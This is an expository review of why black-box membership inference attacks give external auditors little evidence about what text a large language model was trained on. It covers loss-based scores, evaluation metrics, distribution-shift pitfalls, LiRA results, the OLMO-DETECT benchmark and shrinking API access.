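# Limits of black-box membership inference for external auditing of large models

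## What membership inference is and what an outside auditor can see

Membership inference is the attempt to tell, from a machine-learning model's behavior, whether a particular piece of data was in its training data. For a large language model, the piece of data is usually a passage of text, such as a news story, an exam question, or a patient's notes. A passage is a *member* if it was in the training data and a *non-member* if it was not. Researchers call a procedure for telling them apart a *membership inference attack*, or just an attack, because the field grew out of privacy research, where the person running the procedure was assumed to be prying into private data. They use the same name when a regulator runs it.

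Outsiders are interested in these attacks because the developers of leading models rarely disclose what they train on. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, say this secrecy makes it hard to check for copyright infringement, privacy leakage and contaminated test data. An *external auditor*, someone who checks a model without the developer's training data, records or help, can still query the model and study its outputs. Membership inference is meant to turn those outputs into evidence about the training data, but so far it has mostly failed to do so for language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings.

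### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can also score a text that somebody else wrote, by computing the probability of each token in it given the tokens before.

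Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities gives unwieldy numbers, so researchers take the logarithm of each (the *log-probability*) and average. The average with its sign flipped is the *loss*. For a text x of T tokens:

L(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −0.22, so the loss is 3.22 / 3, or about 1.07. If the middle token had a probability of 0.9 instead, the loss would be 0.34. A low loss means that the model gave the text's tokens high probabilities.

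During training, the developer runs the model over the training text, measures its loss, and adjusts the model's billions of parameters (its *weights*) to reduce that loss. Most of the improvement carries over to text the model has never processed, because grammar, common facts and stock phrases recur across texts. The rest is specific to the training text. For example, an odd turn of phrase or a serial number may become more likely only because the model was trained on the passage containing it. Membership inference attacks try to detect this text-specific improvement.

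Training on a passage may lower its loss only slightly. Developers usually go through their pre-training data about once, as Duan and colleagues point out, so a passage that appears once contributes to only one of a great many updates. A text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. Any competent model will assign a low loss to a famous hymn, a standard software licence, or one word repeated over and over. An auditor therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether the model trained on a text or would have predicted it well anyway.

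Developers train large models in stages, and a text can enter at any of them. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the data for each stage of OLMo 2, a model family whose makers publish the whole training pipeline. *Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which the OLMo 2 models learned to predict web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. *Mid-training* is a shorter run on more selective material. For OLMo 2 it reused filtered web pages, papers and Wikipedia, and added instruction data, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and curated mathematics. *Post-training* turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The OLMo 2 developers had the model imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, then rewarded it for solving tasks whose answers a program can check. The same exam question might appear in the first stage because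 someone posted it on a forum, and in the last because the developer used it as a training task.

### The test and its error rates

Every attack computes a score s(x; M) for a text x and a model M, and classifies x as a member if the score reaches a threshold λ, in the notation of Shi and colleagues. The simplest score is the negative loss, which is higher for texts the model predicts well. More elaborate attacks correct the loss for how predictable the text is in general, or use only its least likely tokens.

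Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained imitation models on data they knew and used them to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. They then attacked classifiers built on Google's and Amazon's commercial services, with median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively on retail purchase records. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) got nearly the same performance from a much simpler attack and linked success to *overfitting*, the gap between a model's average loss on fresh data and on its training data. They showed that a large gap is enough to make membership inference possible, but that a rigged training procedure can leak membership without one.

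At a given threshold, an attack has a *true-positive rate*, the share of members it correctly flags, and a *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither means much without the other. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for random guessing.

Their definition requires members (texts in the training set) and non-members to come from the same population, a condition that later work on language models often broke. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a member or a fresh text from that population, so the attacker can't tell which it is from the text alone, and any advantage has to come from the model. This is a *matched comparison*. If the members are instead Wikipedia articles from 2016 and the non-members are articles from 2025, an attack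 can score well by using differences in dates and topics. A difference between the two groups that is unrelated to training is called a *distribution shift*.

Researchers usually summarize performance across all thresholds with the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

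An AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no auditor would use. For example, one hypothetical attack scores a fifth of members higher than any non-member, and scores the remaining members just as it scores non-members. Another scores a fifth of non-members lower than any member, and cannot tell the rest from members. Both have an AUC of 0.6. With the first attack, an auditor can set a threshold that no non-member passes and still catch 20% of members. With the second, a threshold that lets through 0.1% of non-members catches only 0.125% of members, so a flag is almost worthless as evidence of membership.

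*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for this reason that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Several earlier papers had reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain loss attack identified 0% of members. Some recent work follows the advice, including *LeakBoost* (2026), which gives AUC only for comparison with older studies. Papers on language models have been slower to change. Duan and colleagues and Yi and Li both report AUC first, and Yi and Li's second metric is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

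Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, most of the texts an attack flags can be non-members if few of the candidates are members. For example, an auditor might test 10,000 texts, 1% of which are members, using an attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The attack would flag 20 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 4% of the 515 flags would be correct.

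A flagged text is about four times as likely to be a member as a text picked at random, but a flag is still too weak to present to a developer as proof. For even half of the flags to be right, with the true-positive rate unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. Published evaluations don't show this problem because researchers tend to build test sets with as many members as non-members, and on such a set the same attack would be right in 80% of its flags. An outsider also seldom knows the share of members among the candidates, which is 1% in this example, and without it cannot tell how likely a flag is to be right.

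### What an outsider can see

How much of this an auditor can compute depends on their access. The most limited level is *text-only access*, where the auditor sends prompts and sees the words the model writes. With *log-probability access*, the auditor can also supply a text and get back the probability of each of its tokens, which is enough to compute a loss. *Fine-tuning access* lets the auditor train the model further on chosen texts and observe how it changes. Someone with the weights can run the model at will and inspect all its internals. Someone with the training corpus can search it for the text, which makes inference mostly unnecessary.

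The literature confusingly uses "black-box" for both of the first two levels. Shokri and colleagues called their attacks black-box because the attacker sees no weights, but their attacker did see the model's probability for every class. For a language model, the counterpart is the probability of every token in the supplied text, and all five attacks that Duan and colleagues tested start from those probabilities. Shi and colleagues call this grey-box access. Yi and Li do the same and keep "black-box" for text-only access, noting that most existing attacks on language models need per-token probabilities and that commercial interfaces typically return only text. So an attack described as black-box may be one that nobody outside the company could run on a commercial model.

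OpenAI's older "completions" interface had an "echo" option that returned the prompt along with the model's continuation. Combined with log-probabilities, this let outsiders score text of their own choosing. OpenAI later labelled the interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models through it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had replaced earlier models on the interface. In the current interface, documented in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the fields for text the model writes can include log-probabilities, but the fields for text the user supplies cannot.

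The difference matters because an auditor wants the probability of one particular passage, which the model may never write on its own. The auditor can partly work around this by feeding in the start of the passage, requesting the next token, looking for the true token among the alternatives returned with their probabilities, and repeating this for each later token. This method takes one request per token and gives no probability for a true token that is missing from the list. It also assumes that a model trained to answer people will continue a text when given part of it.

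Anthropic offers less than that. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers reach Claude with OpenAI's software kit. This layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty. Anthropic directs developers to its native interface for several other missing features, but not for log-probabilities.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. These covered the token the model chose and its top alternatives, so again only output. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them. The reply was that this was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

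As of late 2026, none of these interfaces gives an outsider the loss of a supplied text. If a model's weights are downloadable, however, anyone with enough hardware can compute the loss directly. Some hosting companies also still offer the older style of interface for such models. For example, Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* lists both an "echo" and a log-probability option.

For the closed models, an auditor can only estimate probabilities by sampling. Yi and Li give the model a passage up to a given word and sample the next word many times. They then count how often the true word appears or, in their preferred version, measure how close the sampled words are to it in meaning. They drew 100 samples per word in most experiments, but only 10 in the one that included commercial models, to save money. Ten samples give a coarse estimate. A word with a 5% probability will fail to appear in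 ten tries about 60% of the time, and the unlikely words are the ones that distinguish a memorable passage from a predictable one.

The companies have also removed some controls that make text-only tests easier to run and repeat. *Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a test gives nearly the same result each time. Anthropic's newer models do not accept values below 1. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language guide to response settings, lists temperature among the parameters that the latest general-use Gemini models no longer support. OpenAI does not let users switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models generate intermediate text before they answer, and their answer is not a plain continuation of the auditor's passage.

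Fine-tuning access is also shrinking. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Three questions an auditor might ask

People who want to know what was in a model's training data usually have one of three goals, and the evidence that would help depends on the goal.

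An auditor may ask whether the developer trained the model on a given *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, and it can make a model look more able than it is. The auditor normally has the candidate text, because either the benchmark is public or its maker requested the audit. A benchmark also has hundreds or thousands of items, so weak evidence from each might add up. A rival or a sceptical researcher will want to show that the benchmark was in the training data, while someone who wants to rely on the score, such as a buyer or a government institute, would like to show that it wasn't.

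An auditor may also want to know whether the model holds a particular secret, such as a password, a home address or a line from a medical record. The person the secret belongs to has the text, but an auditor acting for the public usually doesn't and may not know that the secret exists. The harm comes when the model reveals the secret, so a more direct test than membership inference is *extraction*, which means getting the model to output a training text, or a long part of it, word for word. According to Duan and colleagues, membership inference needs a candidate text and gives information only about that candidate, whereas extraction needs the opening of a text and a way to check that what follows is genuine.

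The third question is whether the training data included dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. The auditor may have no candidate text to test, because the question is about a kind of content, scattered over documents that nobody has listed and some of which the auditor may have no right to possess. People nearly always hope to learn that the data contained no such material.

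To show presence, the auditor needs a false-positive rate low enough that a flag is very unlikely to be an accident. Showing absence instead requires *power*, the probability that the test detects exposure when there is some. An attack with a true-positive rate of 20% has very little power. In the example with 10,000 texts, it leaves 9,485 unflagged, and 80 of those are members. An unflagged text therefore has a 0.84% chance of being a member, down from 1% before the test.

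The same holds for a single text. If an auditor starts at even odds that the developer trained on a document, and this attack doesn't flag it, the auditor should still put the probability at about 46%. Attacks take a candidate text as input, so an auditor checking for dangerous material can't make even this calculation without a document to test.

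## How well the attacks work when members and non-members are comparable

Most attacks on language models start from the loss and are designed to correct its main fault, which is that an easy text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Duan and colleagues tested five of the most common scores. In all five, a lower value points towards membership, so an attacker flips the sign before applying a threshold.

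### Five scores

The plain loss attack uses only L(x; M), the loss of text x under model M. The other four attacks compare that loss with an estimate of what it would have been if M had not been trained on x.

The reference attack takes its estimate from a second model, M_ref:

L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref)

If a hymn has a low loss under both models, the two losses roughly cancel. If only M's loss is low, subtracting the reference model's loss from it gives a negative number, and M may have trained on the hymn. The reference model should have trained on the same kind of data as M but not on the text in question, which is hard to arrange. Developers collect much the same web pages, so a reference model may well have trained on the text too, in which case the subtraction removes the evidence the auditor is looking for. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most gave poor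 results.

The zlib attack replaces the second model with zlib, a common file-compression program:

L(x; M) / zlib(x)

Here zlib(x) is the size of the text after compression. Text that repeats one word many times has a very low loss, but it also compresses to a very small size, so dividing the loss by the compressed size raises the ratio again.

Min-K% looks only at the hard parts of a text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed taking the k% of tokens that the model finds least likely and averaging over those alone:

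(1/|E|) · Σ −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

The score uses only the k% of tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually has a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text would have raised those probabilities. The paper uses k = 20, so the score of a 100-token passage depends on 20 of its tokens.

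The neighbourhood attack compares a text with near-copies of itself. The attacker makes n copies x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ, changes a few words in each, and subtracts their average loss:

L(x; M) − (1/n) · Σ L(x̃ᵢ; M)

A model that has memorized the exact wording should give the original a clearly lower loss than copies that mean almost the same thing.

### Old texts against new ones

Testing an attack requires texts whose membership is known. Developers were keeping their training data secret, so Weijia Shi and colleagues used dates to infer membership. The members in their test set, WikiMIA, are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created before 2017. Models such as LLaMA had almost certainly trained on these pages, because training data usually includes Wikipedia. The non-members are 394 event pages created after the start of 2023, which no earlier model could have trained on. Across five models,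 Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, and the plain loss had an average of 0.67.

The researchers also tested Min-K% on books. Against a version of GPT-3, it had an AUC of 0.88 at separating excerpts of 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized from excerpts of 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied the threshold that best separated those two groups to excerpts from 100 titles in Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted books. In nearly 90% of the titles, more than half of the excerpts passed the threshold, which the researchers called strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books from the collection.

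Every title in Books3 predates 2023, so a threshold that partly separates books by age would flag those titles whether or not GPT-3 had trained on them. GPT-3 may well have trained on them, but this test can't establish that.

Duan and colleagues measured how much dates matter by changing the non-members and nothing else. They attacked the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on the Pile, a public collection of text that comes with a held-out test portion. Members came from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, which makes a matched comparison. For Wikipedia they then ran the attacks again with a different set of non-members, articles created from August 2023 onwards. The members dated from before March 2020. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs were:

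| Attack | Whole Pile, matched | Wikipedia, matched | Wikipedia, later non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Zlib | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The last two columns use the same model and attacks, so the reference attack's rise from 0.579 to 0.796 came entirely from the choice of non-members. A model trained on text from before 2020 gives lower probabilities to later names and events, so its loss partly measures how recent a text is.

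On matched data, no attack reached 0.6 on any part of the Pile except GitHub code, where the zlib attack reached 0.690 on the same model. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates explained all of the earlier success.

### Guessing without the model

A more direct check is to guess membership from the text alone, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that do this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Such a *blind baseline* has no information about what the model trained on, so it should do no better than chance when members and non-members are matched. If it does better, the two groups differ in some way that an attack could also be using.

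Their methods were deliberately crude. One finds all the dates in a text and guesses "member" if the latest falls before a cutoff. Another, a *bag-of-words* classifier, learns from four-fifths of the data which words are more common in members, ignoring word order, and then classifies the remaining fifth. A third looks for rare words or phrases that occur in members and hardly ever in non-members. They tried eight published test sets, one of them made up of captioned images, and on every one a blind baseline beat the best published attack. These are six of the text sets:

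| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (the GPT-3 book test) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, later non-members | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
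| Research papers, February against March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The third row is Duan and colleagues' later-dated test. The reference attack, which used Pythia's probabilities, scored 0.796 on it, but a word-based classifier that never queried Pythia did equally well. For the papers in the fifth row, classifying a paper as a member if it cited only work from before 2022 caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. Even a one-month gap left differences. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

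An attack that loses to a blind baseline may still be picking up some real trace of training along with the dates, but its score on that test set doesn't show how much. In the book test, the AUC of Das and colleagues' blind classifier fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when they made sure that no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data. That is below the 0.88 that Min-K% had reached. Some of the gap might be real evidence of membership, or a better blind classifier might close it.

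In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran similar checks and counted at least ten new attacks tested on data collected this way. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, mostly from mentions of years, and 0.94 on the book test, partly from formatting conventions such as "did not" in place of "didn't".

The earlier study behind the Gutenberg test, also led by Meeus, had tried to prevent this problem by choosing members and non-members with similar publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. The blind classifier still had an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it puts at the start and end of its books. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book only lowered the AUC to 0.889. The books that Gutenberg had put online later also contained less old formatting and fewer offensive words, which the researchers had not anticipated.

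A random split avoids this because chance decides which texts the developer holds back. On the Pile's own split, the blind AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for every kind of text. Duan and colleagues made their test sets from that split by removing held-out texts that largely repeated training texts. On those sets, the blind AUC stayed near 0.5 for everything except GitHub code, where it was 0.679. The best attacks had scored about the same on GitHub, so their success there, the one exception in the matched results, probably came from another distribution shift. Meeus and colleagues then ran the older attacks and five newer ones on the parts that passed the check, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that none did significantly better than chance.

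### Why training leaves so little trace

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a 500-token passage is one part in 30 billion of its training data. In one pass over the data, the passage contributes to a single update, and a great many later updates move the weights in other directions. Weijia Shi and colleagues cite theoretical results that limit how far a model's outputs on members can differ from its outputs on non-members. The limit rises with the number of times a text appears and the size of each update, and falls as the training set grows.

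Duan and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. To test the effect of the amount of data, they attacked saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, always choosing members from the latest 100 steps so that the model had little time to forget them. The AUC started near chance, rose over the first few thousand steps and then slowly declined as the model processed more text. To test the effect of repetition, they attacked models trained on the same data several times, and the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. Non-members also share many phrases with members, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

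But these experiments used attacks that outsiders can afford to run. Perhaps training does leave a clear trace and cheap attacks miss it.

### The strongest attack under ideal conditions

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, using LiRA, the *likelihood ratio attack*. LiRA is among the strongest known attacks, but it usually takes too much compute to run on language models because it requires training many copies of the model. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models of GPT-2's design, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from a large web crawl. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work with strong attacks.

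LiRA works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of texts and train each reference model on a random half of it. With 128 reference models, about 64 will have trained on any given text and about 64 will not.
2. Compute the text's loss under every reference model. Fit one bell curve, p_in, to the losses from models that trained on the text, and another, p_out, to the losses from those that did not.
3. Compute the text's loss under the target model. The score is the height of the first curve at that value divided by the height of the second: Λ(x) = p_in(L(x; M)) / p_out(L(x; M)).
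4. Flag the text if the score reaches a threshold, set so that a chosen share of known non-members, such as 1%, would pass.

The second curve is the text's *null distribution*, which shows how its loss would vary if the model had not trained on it. This solves the problem of easy texts, because LiRA compares a text's loss only with other losses on the same text.

Suppose that a text's loss averages 2.90 under models that trained on it and 2.95 under models that did not, and that the losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss on the text is 2.90, that result is about 1.65 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it did not. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on the text would raise that to about 62%. When the two distributions overlap this much, the loss is weak evidence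 even if the difference between them is measured perfectly.

Hayes and colleagues first trained their target models in the usual way, with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The AUC peaked at 0.699, for the model with 85 million parameters. It was 0.592 at 10 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. More reference models would have helped little, since the last doubling of their number raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

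LiRA clearly beat chance, so a single training pass leaves a detectable signal. The attacks that use less compute missed some of that signal, but not much. But LiRA had advantages that no external auditor has. The attacker knew the target's design and training recipe, and held a pool of text that contained the whole training set.

The attacks worked better when a model went through its training data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters either once on a full dataset or twice on half of it, keeping the number of tokens processed the same. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. When they cut that model's training set from 7 million texts to about 500,000, the AUC reached 0.864 after two passes and was nearly perfect after 13. Membership inference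 first became known as a serious threat to models trained for many passes on small datasets. A higher AUC does not always help an auditor, though. The second pass over the halved dataset did not significantly raise the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the attack would classify a given text the same way if the model had been trained slightly differently. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the random seed, which set the order in which each copy processed the texts. They attacked all the copies using the same set of reference models. The AUC was similar across copies, at 0.752 ± 0.007, but the classification of many individual texts changed from copy to copy.

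They measured this with a *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen copies give opposite verdicts on the same text. A flip rate of zero means the verdict never changes, and 0.5 means it is as random as a coin toss. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. About 40% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, so the less common verdict came up in more than a quarter of the copies. The order of the texts may be part of the reason, because members that a model processes late in training are easier to detect, and the seed determines that order.

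This experiment used only about 500,000 texts, roughly a thirtieth of what the usual rule prescribes for a model of that size, so the percentages may not carry over to normal training. Coin-toss verdicts were also much more common among members than among non-members, only 0.03% of whom had them at the same setting. For an auditor who has managed to fix the false-positive rate, the main concern is therefore missed members. Whether the attack catches a given text can depend on chance differences in ordering that are unrelated to whether the developer used it. Hayes and colleagues are more critical, arguing that when a verdict is this unstable, even a correct flag is an artefact of one training run and does not support a reliable claim about the text.

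### OLMO-DETECT and larger models

One billion parameters is small by current standards. The broadest matched test on larger models is *OLMO-DETECT*, which Tao Shi and colleagues released in October 2026. It uses the OLMo 2 models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Their training data is published, so anyone can check whether a text was in it.

The team took non-members from the same sources as the training data, using held-out portions or material that the OLMo developers had not used. They dropped candidates that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Where the developers had filtered a source for quality, the team chose non-members that had narrowly failed the filter and members that had narrowly passed. A search algorithm then picked the set of members that best matched the non-members in vocabulary and, where dates existed, in date. The two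 sets had the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens. When the team used a bag-of-words classifier to tell members from non-members, its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for each of the nine kinds of text.

Of the 15 attacks tested that need no labelled examples, the best was the zlib attack, one of the oldest, with an AUC of 0.68 averaged over all texts and model sizes. The average across the 15 was 0.58. The tests also included three attacks that learn from known members and non-members. The best of these also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 when its examples came from different kinds of text than the ones it had to judge, as an auditor's examples usually would.

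Larger models were somewhat easier to attack. The average AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, and then only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

The overall figures hide a large difference between kinds of text. These are averages over the eight attacks that had an AUC of at least 0.60 overall:

| Kind of text | Training stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Pre-training | 0.50 |
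| Web pages about mathematics | Pre-training | 0.57 |
| Python code | Pre-training | 0.59 |
| General web pages | Pre-training | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| Chat answers ranked by preference | Post-training | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) with worked reasoning | Post-training | 0.74 |
| GSM8K with worked reasoning | Post-training | 0.90 |

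GSM8K is a benchmark with separate training and test sets. The zlib attack separated GSM8K members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99 on the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.00 on OLMo 3, the next generation of the same family.

The exception is limited to problems that somebody wrote or assembled for a maths dataset. Forum discussions of mathematics were no easier to detect than other forum text. Simple repetition doesn't explain the exception, because the general web pages appeared nine times each in the training data on average, and the MATH problems only 1.5 times. Without the curated maths, the stages hardly differ, and the better attacks average between 0.55 and 0.61. "Little better than chance" is therefore still a fair description in late 2026 for the kinds of text that make up most of a training corpus, but not for curated maths problems.

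Tao Shi and colleagues also made a shifted version of seven of the nine sets by picking the members at random, without matching them to the non-members. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven, and the largest change was 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On the web pages about mathematics, the shift raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31. A poorly matched test can therefore miss a working attack or make a useless one look effective, so subtracting a standard amount from published scores would not correct them.

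A benchmark whose members and non-members are not comparable can also rank attacks in the wrong order. ReCaLL, an attack that measures how much a text's probability changes when known non-members precede it, was the best of the methods Yi and Li ran on WikiMIA, with an average AUC of about 0.85. On OLMO-DETECT its average was 0.46. Its AUC fell to 0.10 on the GSM8K problems, because the non-member problems placed before each text served as examples of the format and made the members easier to predict.

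Other attacks might exceed 0.68. None of these 15 uses a reference model, although the reference attack was the best overall of the five on Pythia, and LiRA depends entirely on reference models.

### Attacks published in 2026

Two attacks from early 2026 have better reported results, but these results don't yet show that an outsider can do much better on matched data.

SimMIA, Yi and Li's sampling method, works with text-only access. On WikiMIA its average AUC was between 0.72 and 0.73, depending on text length. A variant that counts only exact matches of the next word did better, scoring 0.78 to 0.80. But blind classifiers score about 0.99 on WikiMIA, so these results are weak evidence that either version detects membership.

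Their second test set was a stricter version of Duan and colleagues' data, in which Duan's team had dropped any non-member that shared more than a fifth of its seven-word sequences with the training data. This much more aggressive filtering leaves unusual texts as non-members. Meeus and colleagues found that this version mostly fails the blind check, with AUCs of 0.580 for Wikipedia, 0.730 for research papers and 0.860 for GitHub code. On the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, SimMIA's AUCs were 0.648, 0.735 and 0.837 respectively. It clearly beat the blind classifier on Wikipedia, which might be a real effect, but was about level on research papers and behind on GitHub code.

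To test commercial models, Yi and Li built a newer set, WikiMIA-25, with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from March to September 2025. The gap between members and non-members is even longer than in the original WikiMIA.

The other attack, ADRA, needs the model's weights. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* that a model may hold traces of its training data that don't show up in its ordinary outputs. ADRA gives the model the beginning of each candidate text and trains it further, rewarding continuations that resemble the true ending or one of several decoys. The model should learn to reproduce the true ending more readily if the text was in its original training data. The attacker then samples new continuations and scores them by their similarity to the true ending.

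On the old book test, ADRA's stronger variant had an AUC of 0.784 against Llama 2, compared with 0.736 for the best method that leaves the model unchanged. The blind classifiers had scored above 0.9 on those books. On research papers that OLMo 3 had trained on, ADRA reached 0.924, but the non-members were papers from after the training cutoff. This design had let blind baselines succeed on research papers before.

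Yin and colleagues also report 0.984 for detecting whether a model had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the other group of texts in that test, so style alone might separate the two. They set up the data so that either group could serve as the members. This could show whether style explains the result, since a score that responded only to style would do well with one group as members and badly with the other.

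The most informative test of ADRA uses a harder Wikipedia set, which pairs versions of articles from before and after a cutoff date to reduce differences in topic. ADRA reached an AUC of 0.606 on this set, while older attacks based on loss scored between 0.445 and 0.506. If that gain holds up on fully matched data such as OLMO-DETECT, updating the weights reveals information about membership that querying misses. But an AUC of 0.606 is still weak evidence for judging a single text, and outsiders can't run the attack unless the developer offers either the weights or fine-tuning with custom rewards.

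### Whether a minority of texts is easy to detect

A defender of these attacks can fairly object that a poor AUC may hide a few members that an attack identifies with near certainty.

Curated maths can be highly detectable in the same models on which most text is not. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 members that LiRA identified most confidently in one of their normally trained models, and found that they tended to be longer than other texts and to contain more rare terms. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect. These findings suggest that a long document full of unusual names or codes, which the developer used near the end of training, would be a much better candidate for membership inference than a typical web page.

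Duan and colleagues found that the attacks were near-random at a false-positive rate of 1%, as they were when measured by AUC. The attacks would have done better at that rate if a useful number of ordinary texts were easy to identify. On the research papers from February and March 2023, the best attack caught 2.5% of members at the same rate, and a list of words did slightly better.

Some of the confident detections are also partly luck. In the experiment with 127 copies, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 42% of the correct flags were for texts with a flip rate of 0.4 or more. Many of those texts would often have gone unflagged if the same data had been ordered differently, so they did not belong to a fixed minority of memorable texts.

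An outside auditor would also have to know which texts belong to the detectable minority. The auditor can see a text's length and unusual wording, but not its place in the training order. A high score does not identify these texts by itself, because non-members that are easy to predict also score highly. LiRA addresses this by training dozens of models without the text, which an auditor can seldom afford.

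## What counts as having been in the training data

The tests described so far sort every text into members and non-members, but a text can also reach a model in altered form, in pieces or second-hand. An exam question, for example, could have got into a model in at least five ways:

- **Exact membership:** the training data contains the question word for word.
- **Near-duplicate:** the data contains it with small differences, such as a changed name or a missing comma.
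- **Paraphrase or translation:** the data contains the same question in other words.
- **Facts from other texts:** no training text asks the question, but some of them supply what is needed to answer it.
- **Inheritance:** the developer trained on text that another model wrote, and that other model had trained on the question.

Membership inference in its standard form recognizes only exact membership.

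### Unseen texts are partly seen

Duan and colleagues measured how much non-members share with the training data by taking held-out texts from the Pile and computing the percentage of their 7-grams (sequences of seven consecutive words) that also occur in the training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for biomedical papers, 62.3% for legal texts and 76.9% for GitHub code. So most of the 7-grams in a typical "unseen" code file were in the training data, though they may come from many different files. Wikipedia articles written after the training cutoff overlapped much less, at 13.9%, which helps explain why attacks appear to work on them.

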